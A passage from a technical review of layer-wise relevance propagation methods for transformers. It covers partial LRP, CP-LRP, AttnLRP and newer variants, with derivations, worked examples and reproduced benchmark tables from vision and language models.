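Some results tables use the label "LRP" for partial LRP and others use it for full LRP. In the ViT comparison by Chefer and colleagues, a column headed only "LRP" contains 50.49 and 19.64, exactly the scores of partial LRP in their 2020 paper. The match suggests that they reused the earlier results, or at least the earlier code. A reader who took this heading to mean full LRP would conclude that full LRP beats raw attention on ViT, when it did worse.

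*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same label for full LRP. In the ImageNet segmentation test, its LRP baseline on DeiT scored 50.96 for pixel accuracy, 55.87 for mAP and 32.82 for mIoU. Each score is within 0.2 points of full LRP's 2020 score on ViT-base and far below partial LRP's.

In a third case, the scores don't establish whether "LRP" means partial or full LRP. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tested explanations on images with small changes designed to mislead the model. On ViT, their "LRP" had an mIoU of 0.60, which looks more like partial than full LRP. But the five baselines, from raw attention up to transformer attribution, rise in steps of exactly 0.02 on every segmentation measure, for all three models and all three datasets. Measured scores are rarely this regular, so the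 table is weak evidence of which method was used or how it ranks against the others.

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) lists partial and full LRP as separate baselines. It describes partial LRP as relevance at the model's final layer but doesn't specify whether this means the attention map or the token vectors. It cites the 2019 translation paper by Voita and colleagues for the method, as Wu and colleagues do, although that paper contains no such heatmap.

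The papers differ more in what they call the baseline than in how they describe it. Chefer and colleagues, in both papers, and Wu and colleagues, in the SaCo study, use the relevance of the last attention map. The 2021 paper adds that the heads are averaged, but the treatment of negative relevance remains unspecified. The SaCo paper does not name the code used to compute its partial LRP scores.

Such details can affect SaCo more than a masking test, because SaCo uses the size of the relevances as well as their order. Suppose three groups have relevances of 4, 1 and −5, and removing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The relevances rank the first group correctly against the other two, but put the second and third in the wrong order. The differences in relevance are 3, 9 and 6, so SaCo is $(3+9-6)/18$, or 0.33. Setting the −5 to zero changes the differences to 3, 4 and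 1, and SaCo rises to $(3+4-1)/8$, or 0.75. The order of the groups stays the same, so a masking test that removes them one by one would give the same score. Rescaling a whole map leaves SaCo unchanged.

### Newer LRP variants as baselines

Recent papers increasingly use newer forms of LRP as baselines. *Token Transformation Matters* includes full LRP, CP-LRP and transformer attribution but not partial LRP. The omission is probably not a judgment on the method, because the same first author led the SaCo study, which was published that year and included partial LRP as a baseline. On DeiT, *Revisiting LRP* (2025) compares its method only with AttnLRP and a reduced version of that method, so it does not directly show how much AttnLRP improves on partial LRP.

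Newer architectures give a more basic reason to look elsewhere. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, developed propagation rules for vision transformers that shrink their grid of tokens from stage to stage, building on AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Some of these models, such as Swin, compute attention only within local windows. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear operation. Nishankar and colleagues point out that rollout is undefined once attention is windowed and that the original form of LRP cannot run on such networks at all. The standard recipe for partial LRP needs a [CLS] row in a softmax attention map and a propagation rule for every layer above it, so it does not carry over either. (Hu and colleagues do report scores for both rollout and LRP on Swin, which must involve some adaptation.)

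Nishankar and colleagues also show why good localization is poor evidence that relevance is valid. When they extended AttnLRP to five of these networks without new rules, relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over, yet the heatmaps still located objects well. On datasets of large, centered objects, placing the same blob in the middle of every image reached the top score in the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Neither the 2020 segmentation test nor the DETR test included such a blob, so it is unknown how much of partial LRP's score the blob alone would have achieved.

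## Holding attention weights and normalization constant: Ali et al., 2022

Partial LRP avoids most of a transformer's difficult operations by stopping at the last attention map. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) instead carried relevance down to the input tokens. Their method, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes through the queries and keys. It also treats LayerNorm's scale factor as a constant. In their tests on text and graphs, it beat every method they compared it with, though most of the improvement came from the change to LayerNorm and little from holding the attention weights constant.

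### Gradient × input as an LRP rule

Ali and colleagues started from gradient × input, a simple method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the class score $f$ with respect to it:

$$R(x_i)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

One can compute the same product at every layer. If a layer has inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, the chain rule connects their relevances:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j R(y_j)\,\frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

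In a linear layer, the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, and the formula becomes the basic LRP rule. At a ReLU, the formula leaves relevance unchanged, as LRP does. Gradient × input is therefore a form of LRP, and a layer conserves relevance if the total is the same at its input and output. Ali and colleagues found that attention heads and LayerNorm do not conserve relevance.

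### Attention heads

Let $x_j$ be the tokens that supply keys and values, and $x'_i$ the tokens that supply queries. In self-attention these are the same tokens. If the value matrix counts as a separate linear layer, the head computes

$$y_i=\sum_j A[i,j]\,x_j .$$

A token $x_j$ affects the output through its content and also through its key, which changes the attention weights. A query token affects the output only through the weights. Gradient × input includes all of these effects. The content alone accounts for the full relevance of the output, so anything that comes through the weights is extra. Proposition 3.1 gives the size of this extra term:

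$$\sum_j R(x_j)+\sum_i R(x'_i)=\sum_i R(y_i)+2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i,x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}.$$

The vector $s_i$ contains query $i$'s scores before the softmax, and $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance between these scores and the token vectors, with each token weighted by its attention weight. The keys and the queries each contribute one such covariance, which gives the factor of 2. The term is unlikely to be zero, since the head computes the scores from the token vectors. Ali and colleagues state the result for scores and tokens with mean zero, but it holds without this assumption because both extra terms in their general formula are already covariances.

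Their remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants when computing the explanation. The head is then a linear layer with weights $A[i,j]$, and the basic rule applies to each coordinate:

$$R(x_j)=\sum_i \frac{A[i,j]\,x_j}{\sum_k A[i,k]\,x_k}\,R(y_i).$$

The query tokens don't appear in this formula, so $R(x'_i)=0$.

Suppose an attention head has two one-dimensional tokens, 2 and 1, and a query of 1. Each score is the product of token and query, so the scores are 2 and 1. These give attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output, the weighted sum of the tokens, is 1.731. Suppose this output is also the class score.

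With fixed weights, each token's relevance is its term in the sum, 0.731 · 2 and 0.269 · 1. Gradient × input also counts the change in the weights. If token 1's value rises slightly, the output rises by 0.731 times the increase because of the value itself, and by another 0.197 times the increase because its attention weight also rises. The derivative is 0.928, and multiplying it by token 1's value of 2 gives a relevance of 1.855.

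| Input | Gradient × input | Fixed attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1, value 2 | 1.855 | 1.462 |
| Token 2, value 1 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
| Query, value 1 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Total | 2.124 | 1.731 |

The total relevance from gradient × input exceeds the class score by 0.393, twice the covariance of 0.197. Holding the attention weights constant makes the total equal the class score, but assigns no relevance to the query. In self-attention, a token that supplies a query can still receive relevance through its own value or through the residual connection.

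### LayerNorm

For the centering and scaling steps of LayerNorm, Proposition 3.2 states that gradient × input gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the factor in front is about 0.00001, so only about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance survives.

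This happens because LayerNorm removes the scale of its input. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Doubling the original vector to (6, 2) gives the same result. The sum of gradient × input over all entries measures how the score responds to scaling the whole vector, and LayerNorm makes that response almost zero. Individual entries can still have large relevances, but these must nearly cancel. In the original transformer block, LayerNorm follows every residual sum, so every path to the input passes through it.

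Ali and colleagues again hold the changing factor constant. With the scale $\alpha=1/\sqrt{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$ fixed, only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is linear. The basic rule then gives

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j \frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac1N\right)}{\sum_k x_k\left(\delta_{kj}-\frac1N\right)}\,R(y_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of values averaged and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The scale cancels. (Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, whereas LayerNorm normally averages over the coordinates of one token. The algebra is the same.)

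This rule conserves total relevance, but the individual shares can still be large. LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and (101, 99) into (1, −1), but a relevance of 1 on the first output splits into 1.5 and −0.5 for the first vector and into 50.5 and −49.5 for the second. A vector whose mean is large compared with its spread can therefore still produce the exploding shares that Chefer and colleagues found in residual sums.

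### Implementation by detaching

Both rules can be implemented with an existing operation in neural network software, usually called detach, which keeps a number's value but stops gradients from passing through it. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights in every head and the square root in every LayerNorm, then run ordinary gradient × input. The prediction stays the same, and the explanation takes one backward pass. On a dataset of film reviews, this took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input, because the detached parts need no derivatives.

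All other layers keep their ordinary gradients. This conserves relevance through ReLU but not through GELU, whose output is its input times a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so a relevance of 1 grows to 1.29. At an input of −1, a relevance of 1 becomes −0.53. The 2022 method therefore does not fully conserve relevance in a network with GELU unless one also detaches the gate.

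### Results on text and graphs

Ali and colleagues first compared the total relevance of the input vectors with the model's output score, for a text model and a handwritten digit model. With both rules, the two were close for most examples. They attribute the remaining differences to biases. With unmodified gradient × input, the totals were far off, and on digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output. The new rules conserve relevance by design, so this check shows that the problem and the remedy matter in trained networks, but not that the relevance goes to the right words.

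Ali et al. (2022) ran perturbation tests on nine datasets. Seven contain text: film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), three tweet tasks from TweetEval, and two dialogue datasets from SILICONE (Meld-S and Semaine). The other two contain graphs. MNIST superpixels represents each digit as a set of connected image patches, and BACE has 1,522 molecules labeled by whether they bind to a particular enzyme. The graph model was a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer adapted to graphs.

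The activation test starts with an empty graph or a sentence of placeholder tokens and restores the inputs from most to least relevant. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so a higher score is better.

| Dataset | Gradient × input | Attention fixed | LayerNorm fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
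| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| BACE | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

The pruning test removes inputs in order of absolute relevance, smallest first, and measures the squared change in the model's output scores. A smaller change is better, because removing irrelevant inputs should have little effect on the scores.

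| Dataset | Gradient × input | Attention fixed | LayerNorm fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| SST-2 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Tweets, emotion | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate | 6.69 | 6.43 | 5.02 | 4.88 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Meld-S | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| Semaine | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| MNIST superpixels | 18.06 | 18.03 | 17.55 | 17.49 |
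| BACE | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.61 |

Treating both the attention weights and the normalization as constant gave the best score on every dataset in the two tests, ahead of raw attention, rollout and the gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues. The largest gap to the gradient-based method was on MNIST superpixels, where the activation score was 0.948, compared with 0.426 for the gradient-based method.

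Fixing LayerNorm alone achieved between 79% and 98% of the full improvement in the activation test. Fixing attention alone scored slightly worse than plain gradient × input on IMDB and BACE in the activation test, and on BACE, tweet sentiment and Meld-S in the pruning test. Once LayerNorm was fixed, also fixing attention helped in all 18 comparisons, though usually only slightly. Ali and colleagues give no error estimates, so a gain of 0.001 on SST-2 is not informative by itself, but the consistent direction of the gains suggests a real, small benefit. These results are strong evidence for the LayerNorm rule and only modest evidence for restricting relevance to the value path.

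The experiments also don't include a standard vision transformer. The only images are MNIST superpixels, which are much simpler than photographs and passed through only two layers. CP-LRP's near-zero SaCo scores on three vision transformers, described earlier, are therefore not a failed replication.

### The choice of where to attend

The main argument for fixing the attention weights is that it divides the score consistently with little computation. Relevance sums to the output, apart from biases and activation functions, so a user can meaningfully add it up over several words. Ali and colleagues used this to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by collecting the relevance of names in film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the model most toward a positive prediction were mostly common Western male ones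 such as "lee" and "barry", while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed it most toward a negative one. Fixing the weights also has a precedent in earlier work, which treated the gates of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in the same way.

The objection is that choosing where to attend is part of the computation. In the example above, setting the query to zero would make both attention weights 0.5 and lower the score from 1.731 to 1.5, yet the query has no relevance. More troublingly, token 2 has a relevance of 0.269, apparently in favor of the class, but deleting it would leave all the attention on token 1 and raise the score to 2. Token 2 adds to the sum but takes attention away from token 1, which would have contributed more.

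The same problem limits the study of names. If a name makes the model attend to a harsher word elsewhere in the review, CP-LRP credits that word and not the name. AttnLRP has rules for the query–key path that CP-LRP omits. Leave-one-out tests, which delete one input at a time, can show how much the omission matters.

### Fixed attention in vision transformers

Two methods from 2026 hold the same quantities constant in vision transformers. *DAVE* derives this from the gradient. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input, so the layer's derivative is the sum of the matrix itself and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. For token 1 in the example above, these are 0.731 and 0.197. DAVE drops the second term for attention weights, LayerNorm's scale and the GELU gate, on the grounds that it reacts strongly to tiny changes in the image. Up to this point,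 the method is essentially CP-LRP with the GELU gate also held constant.

It then computes maps for 50 altered copies of the image, with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees, small shifts and noise. It turns each map back to the original orientation and averages them, which suppresses grid patterns that come from cutting the image into patches. Finally, it multiplies the average by the original image.

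One test arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measures how much of the positive relevance for a class falls on the correct photograph. A map that was the same for every class would average 25%, so this test penalizes class-insensitive methods, unlike the segmentation tests described earlier. The table gives the results in percent for four transformers of the same size that were trained differently.

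| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| Transformer attribution | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| Gradient × input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |

DAVE also placed the largest share of relevance inside the object's bounding box on three of the four models. On the fourth, ViT-B, transformer attribution placed 80.82% there, compared with 78.60% for DAVE. These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from holding the attention weights constant, because *DAVE* reports no scores for CP-LRP or for its own method without averaging.

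*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a Routing Game in which two players choose routes from the output back to the input. Each negative weight on a route passes the turn to the opponent, and a pixel's relevance is the weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's. With the standard settings, the game reproduces an LRP rule that counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once. A temperature parameter changes how strongly routes favor large contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the larger gets 75% of the routes at the standard temperature of 1 and 94% at 0.4. At attention layers, the routes follow the model's attention weights and continue only through the values.

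The tests used ViT-B and 565 ImageNet photographs with pixel-level object outlines. In the table below, object share is the fraction of absolute relevance that falls on the object. Pixel flipping is the area under the class-score curve as the most relevant 20% of pixels are removed. Noise sensitivity is the largest relative change in the relevance map across 50 slightly noisy copies of an image. The last column is the rank correlation between maps before and after randomizing most of the model's weights. It should be near zero if the map depends on what the model has learned.

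| Method | Object share (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Noise sensitivity (lower is better) | Correlation after randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.450 |
| Routing Game, standard | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.454 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.124 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.615 | 7.60 | 1.062 | −0.175 |
| DAVE | 0.491 | 7.37 | 0.781 | 0.178 |

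The tuned Routing Game put the most relevance on the object, but AttnLRP, which also follows the query–key path, was better at finding pixels that affect the model. AttnLRP still did better at this when the researchers tuned both methods for faithfulness instead (6.78 against 6.12). The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, even though the Routing Game kept its old settings there while the other methods were tuned again. The Routing Game's lead in localization is therefore probably not just a result of trying 672 settings against AttnLRP's 11.

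In the most direct test of fixed attention, an ablation, the researchers let the full gradient through the attention block, and the tuned game's object share fell from 0.711 to 0.624. This supports closing the query–key path, but they had chosen the other settings with the path closed, which favors that version. The ablation also measures agreement with object outlines rather than faithfulness to the model.

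The standard game's low noise sensitivity fits the claim that fixed attention gives stable maps. However, when the researchers randomized ViT-B's weights, the standard game's maps changed less than those of any other method tested, so part of this stability may come from the image and the architecture rather than from what the model learned. The randomization left the query, key and value matrices and LayerNorm intact, which may have helped the maps keep their structure.

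DAVE's object share was below AttnLRP's here, although DAVE had beaten AttnLRP by almost 18 points in its original bounding-box test on ViT-B. The object share penalizes negative relevance in the background, while the original test ignored negative relevance. The researchers also tuned AttnLRP's settings, and the best settings they found for DAVE used no rotations or shifts. These comparisons can't establish whether closing the query–key path makes explanations of vision transformers more or less faithful, because neither paper tests CP-LRP itself and the Routing Game differs from AttnLRP in more than its treatment of attention.

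## Propagating through the softmax and the position embeddings

AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the query–key path, so relevance reaches the activations that determine the attention weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with CP-LRP on photographs and text. On vision transformers, the two methods performed almost equally well once both used the same rule for linear layers. On language models, AttnLRP performed much better, but about half of its advantage came from parts of the network other than attention. Later tests give conflicting results about which method is better.

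### Why follow every path

Value-only propagation can miss how a question directs a model's attention. Achtibat and colleagues gave LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta, an article on Mount Everest and asked how high climbers got in 1922. The words of the question presumably matter largely because they make the model attend to one number in the article and not another. CP-LRP misses this influence, as it does with the names in film reviews. In this example, it put much of the relevance on the start-of-text marker and highlighted unrelated words such as "attracts", while AttnLRP gave the correct number the most relevance. One hand-picked example is weak evidence, but the difference it illustrates follows from the two methods' propagation rules.

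Closing the path also leaves queries and keys without any relevance, so CP-LRP can't be used to study the matrices that compute them.

Newer models contain more operations of this kind. In LLaMA 2, every feed-forward network multiplies one vector by a gate, a second vector computed from the same input. Mixtral 8x7b has several feed-forward networks in each layer, and a softmax called a router determines which of them process a token and how much weight each one's output gets. An explanation that treats attention weights, gates and routing as constants describes how content moved through the model given those values, but not what caused them.

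### Splitting a product equally

Achtibat and colleagues derived their rules from first-order Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a chosen reference point by one linear term per input plus a constant. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its term, and the constant absorbs the rest, as a bias would.

For a product $ab$, expanding at the actual values gives both factors a term of $ab$, so they get equal shares. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, lead to the same split if a missing factor counts as zero, because neither factor produces anything alone. An attention weight of 0.67 and a value of 3 therefore get half each, where the rule of Ding and colleagues gave them 18% and 82%. Rescaling the value matrix no longer changes the split. Summed over the coordinates of a head's output, the relevance of an attention weight is

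$$R_A[i,j]=\sum_d A[i,j]\,V[j,d]\,\frac{R_O[i,d]}{2\,O[i,d]+\varepsilon}.$$

This is half of what partial LRP assigns to the same entry. The normalization by Chefer and colleagues also halves it, so the two methods agree up to this point.

### The softmax rule on three logits

The softmax turns logits $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$. Expanding it at the actual logits gives

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Bigl(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr).$$

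The bracket compares the relevance of a weight with the relevance it would have if the total were divided in proportion to attention. It is positive for a token that contributes more than this proportional share.

Suppose a query has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens with one-dimensional values of 3, 1 and 2. The head's output is 2.42, which we also take as the class score. The product rule gives 1.21 to the values and 1.21 to the weights. The table shows how the weights' share propagates through the softmax.

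| Token | Logit | Weight | Value | Relevance of weight | Relevance of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.122 | −0.174 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.000 | | 1.210 | 0.212 |

Token 2 has 24% of the attention but only 10% of the relevance, because its value is low. A higher logit for this token would draw attention away from tokens with higher values, so the logit gets negative relevance. Token 3's logit gets no relevance because that logit is zero. Adding 1 to all three logits would leave the weights unchanged but turn the relevances into 0.58, −0.35 and −0.02. Only their total would stay the same, so the relevance of a single logit means little by itself.

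The constant absorbs the remaining 1.00, more than 80% of the relevance that reached the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because the softmax has a constant part, since it outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens even when all logits are zero. Rules that force conservation can be numerically unstable. For example, passing relevance through the softmax unchanged would give token 3's logit 0.09. Because that logit is zero, the next step back would divide 0.09 by zero or by a tiny stabilizer. On the Everest article, this rule produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

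The earlier example with two tokens and a query shows how much the open path changes. The score was 1.731.

| Input | CP-LRP | Gradient × input | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.462 | 1.855 | 0.829 |
| Token 2 | 0.269 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| Query | 0 | 0.197 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.731 | 2.124 | 0.964 |

For this single head, AttnLRP's values are exactly half the average of the other two columns. The query now has some relevance, and token 2 has a smaller share than under CP-LRP. Token 2's relevance is still positive, even though deleting the token would raise the score to 2. AttnLRP therefore reduces the error of value-only propagation without removing it.

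The halving also compounds across layers. Content that reached the output through the values of three successive attention layers keeps only an eighth of its relevance along that path, while content that stayed on the residual connections keeps all of it.

For normalization layers, expanding at the actual input loses almost all the relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues expand around zero instead and arrive at the rule of Ali and colleagues. The Taylor framework thus allows several rules for the same operation, and the choice among them depends partly on which gives usable results.

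### Results on vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues tested three vision transformers on 3,200 ImageNet images. They set pixels to zero, once from least to most relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting class-score curves. A random order gives an area of zero, and a larger area is better.

The basic LRP rule produced noisy heatmaps for vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues used the γ-rule in linear layers outside attention. This rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. If three inputs contribute 2, 2 and −1, the basic rule assigns them 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 of the relevance. With $\gamma=1$, the positive contributions count double, and the shares become 4/7, 4/7 and −1/7. They chose γ by a perturbation test and also applied the γ-rule to CP-LRP.

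| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Last attention map weighted by gradient | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |

(KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from predictions on 2,000 partly masked copies of each image.)

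On ViT-B-16, the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, whereas the full AttnLRP rules added only another 0.13. On ViT-L-32, the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP was 0.07, with a standard error of 0.04 for each score, so it may be due to chance. Achtibat and colleagues call the gap minimal for standard vision transformers and recommend skipping the softmax when efficiency matters. Closing the query–key path therefore lowers the score very little in these models. The result also suggests a reason for CP-LRP's near-zero SaCo scores in Wu and colleagues' study. If that study used the basic rule, noise in the linear layers may have lowered the scores more than the closed path did.

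Achtibat and colleagues did not test partial LRP. They excluded the LRP rules of Voita and of Chefer and colleagues because the rules were numerically unstable in preliminary experiments. Partial LRP mostly avoids this problem by stopping early.

### Results on language models

For text, Achtibat and colleagues used the same area measure on LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, replacing the vectors of removed tokens with zeros. They used 4,000 samples for each of two tasks: classifying IMDB film reviews and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

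They also tested Mixtral and the encoder–decoder model Flan-T5-XL on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. Here the score is the share of correctly answered questions for which the token ranked most relevant was part of the marked answer. The score assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, so a relevance map counts as wrong if it ranks a decisive word of the question first.

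The table starts from CP-LRP and replaces its rules with those of AttnLRP one kind of layer at a time. The last filled row in each column is the complete AttnLRP method.

| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
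| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP rules in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in feed-forward gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Also in routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Every replacement helped. Attention accounted for 47% of the total gain on reviews, 53% on Wikipedia and 43% on Mixtral. The gates and the router accounted for the rest, so much of CP-LRP's deficit on these models comes from restrictions outside attention. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such layers. Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by treating the gates as constants, but did not test a version that propagates relevance through the gates and not through the attention softmax. That version could recover part of the loss with little extra computation.

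The gradient-based method, which needs no LRP, beat CP-LRP on three of the four tasks and tied with AttnLRP on Flan-T5, but it was less precise than AttnLRP. On Flan-T5, the intersection over union between its positive relevance and the marked answer was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for AttnLRP.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. In the small language model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues looked for neurons that contributed to the answer "Arctic" in a sentence about where the ice bear lives. One of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Both neurons are in feed-forward layers, which CP-LRP also reaches, so the experiment shows that relevance inside the network is useful but doesn't show that it must be propagated through the query–key path.

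### Later tests disagree by model

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on subject-verb agreement. A model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. They explained the difference between the two forms' scores, so that the contributions of words that favor both equally would cancel. A parser marked the subjects in about 29,000 natural sentences.

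They also included ALTI-Logit, which restricts propagation further than CP-LRP does. ALTI-Logit treats attention weights as constants and does not trace the output of feed-forward networks back to the tokens. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.080 |
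| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, where the most restricted of the three methods did best. On each of the six models, two other measures, the rank of the subject and the share of positive relevance on it, gave the same order for AttnLRP and CP-LRP as the first measure. Llama has gated feed-forward networks, which may explain part of AttnLRP's lead there. BERT and GPT-2 have no gates, so gates can't explain why their results differ, and Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand the difference. Two of them, Lapuschkin and Samek, had also worked on AttnLRP, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain why it did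 worse on GPT-2.

As with human rationales, agreement with a marked subject does not prove faithfulness. Two recent applications found little difference between the methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared them by perturbation on 60 language model failures from four benchmarks, and they performed comparably. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced AttnLRP with the fixed-attention rule in STATE, a model of cell data, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.999 in one analysis and 0.946 in another. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that AttnLRP can give different explanations for the same function when it is implemented differently.

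### Relevance that belongs to positions

According to Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues in *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods, even AttnLRP, assign no relevance to a token's position in the sequence. Their method adds this relevance to the heatmap.

The simplest case is a learned position embedding $P_i$, which the model adds to the token's own vector $E_i$ at the input. The basic rule for sums splits the relevance of each coordinate of $z_i=E_i+P_i$:

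$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{E_i+P_i+\varepsilon}.$$

If the token contributes 2 to a coordinate, the position contributes 1, and the coordinate has a relevance of 6, the position receives 2 of that relevance. A method that propagates relevance to the pixels only through $E_i$ loses this share. Position embeddings received 16.75% of the total relevance in DeiT Tiny, 22.39% in DeiT Small and 9.22% in DeiT Base.

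LLaMA and many other language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by angles proportional to the token's position. Because both rotate, their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a constant. Bakish and colleagues treat it as a factor in a product, so it gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They collect this position relevance separately in each layer, keep only the positive entries, and add each position's sum over all layers to the positive relevance of the token there.

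Dropping negative entries means that the final map no longer adds up to the score, even though Bakish and colleagues criticize earlier methods for violating conservation. Their theoretical example of AttnLRP failing is also unconvincing. In it, every token in an attention layer has the same constant value and only the distance between tokens affects the attention weights, so AttnLRP gives all tokens zero relevance. But the example omits the softmax, which would make the weights add up to one and the output the same constant regardless of position.

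### Tests of position relevance

Bakish and colleagues ran masking tests on DeiT with ImageNet images, using maps for both the predicted class and the correct class. Each cell in the table gives AttnLRP's score, then the combined method's score.

| Model | Least relevant first, predicted (higher is better) | Least relevant first, correct (higher is better) | Most relevant first, predicted (lower is better) | Most relevant first, correct (lower is better) | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) |
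|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.2 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 50.2 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 8.0 → 9.2 | 50.1 → 51.4 |
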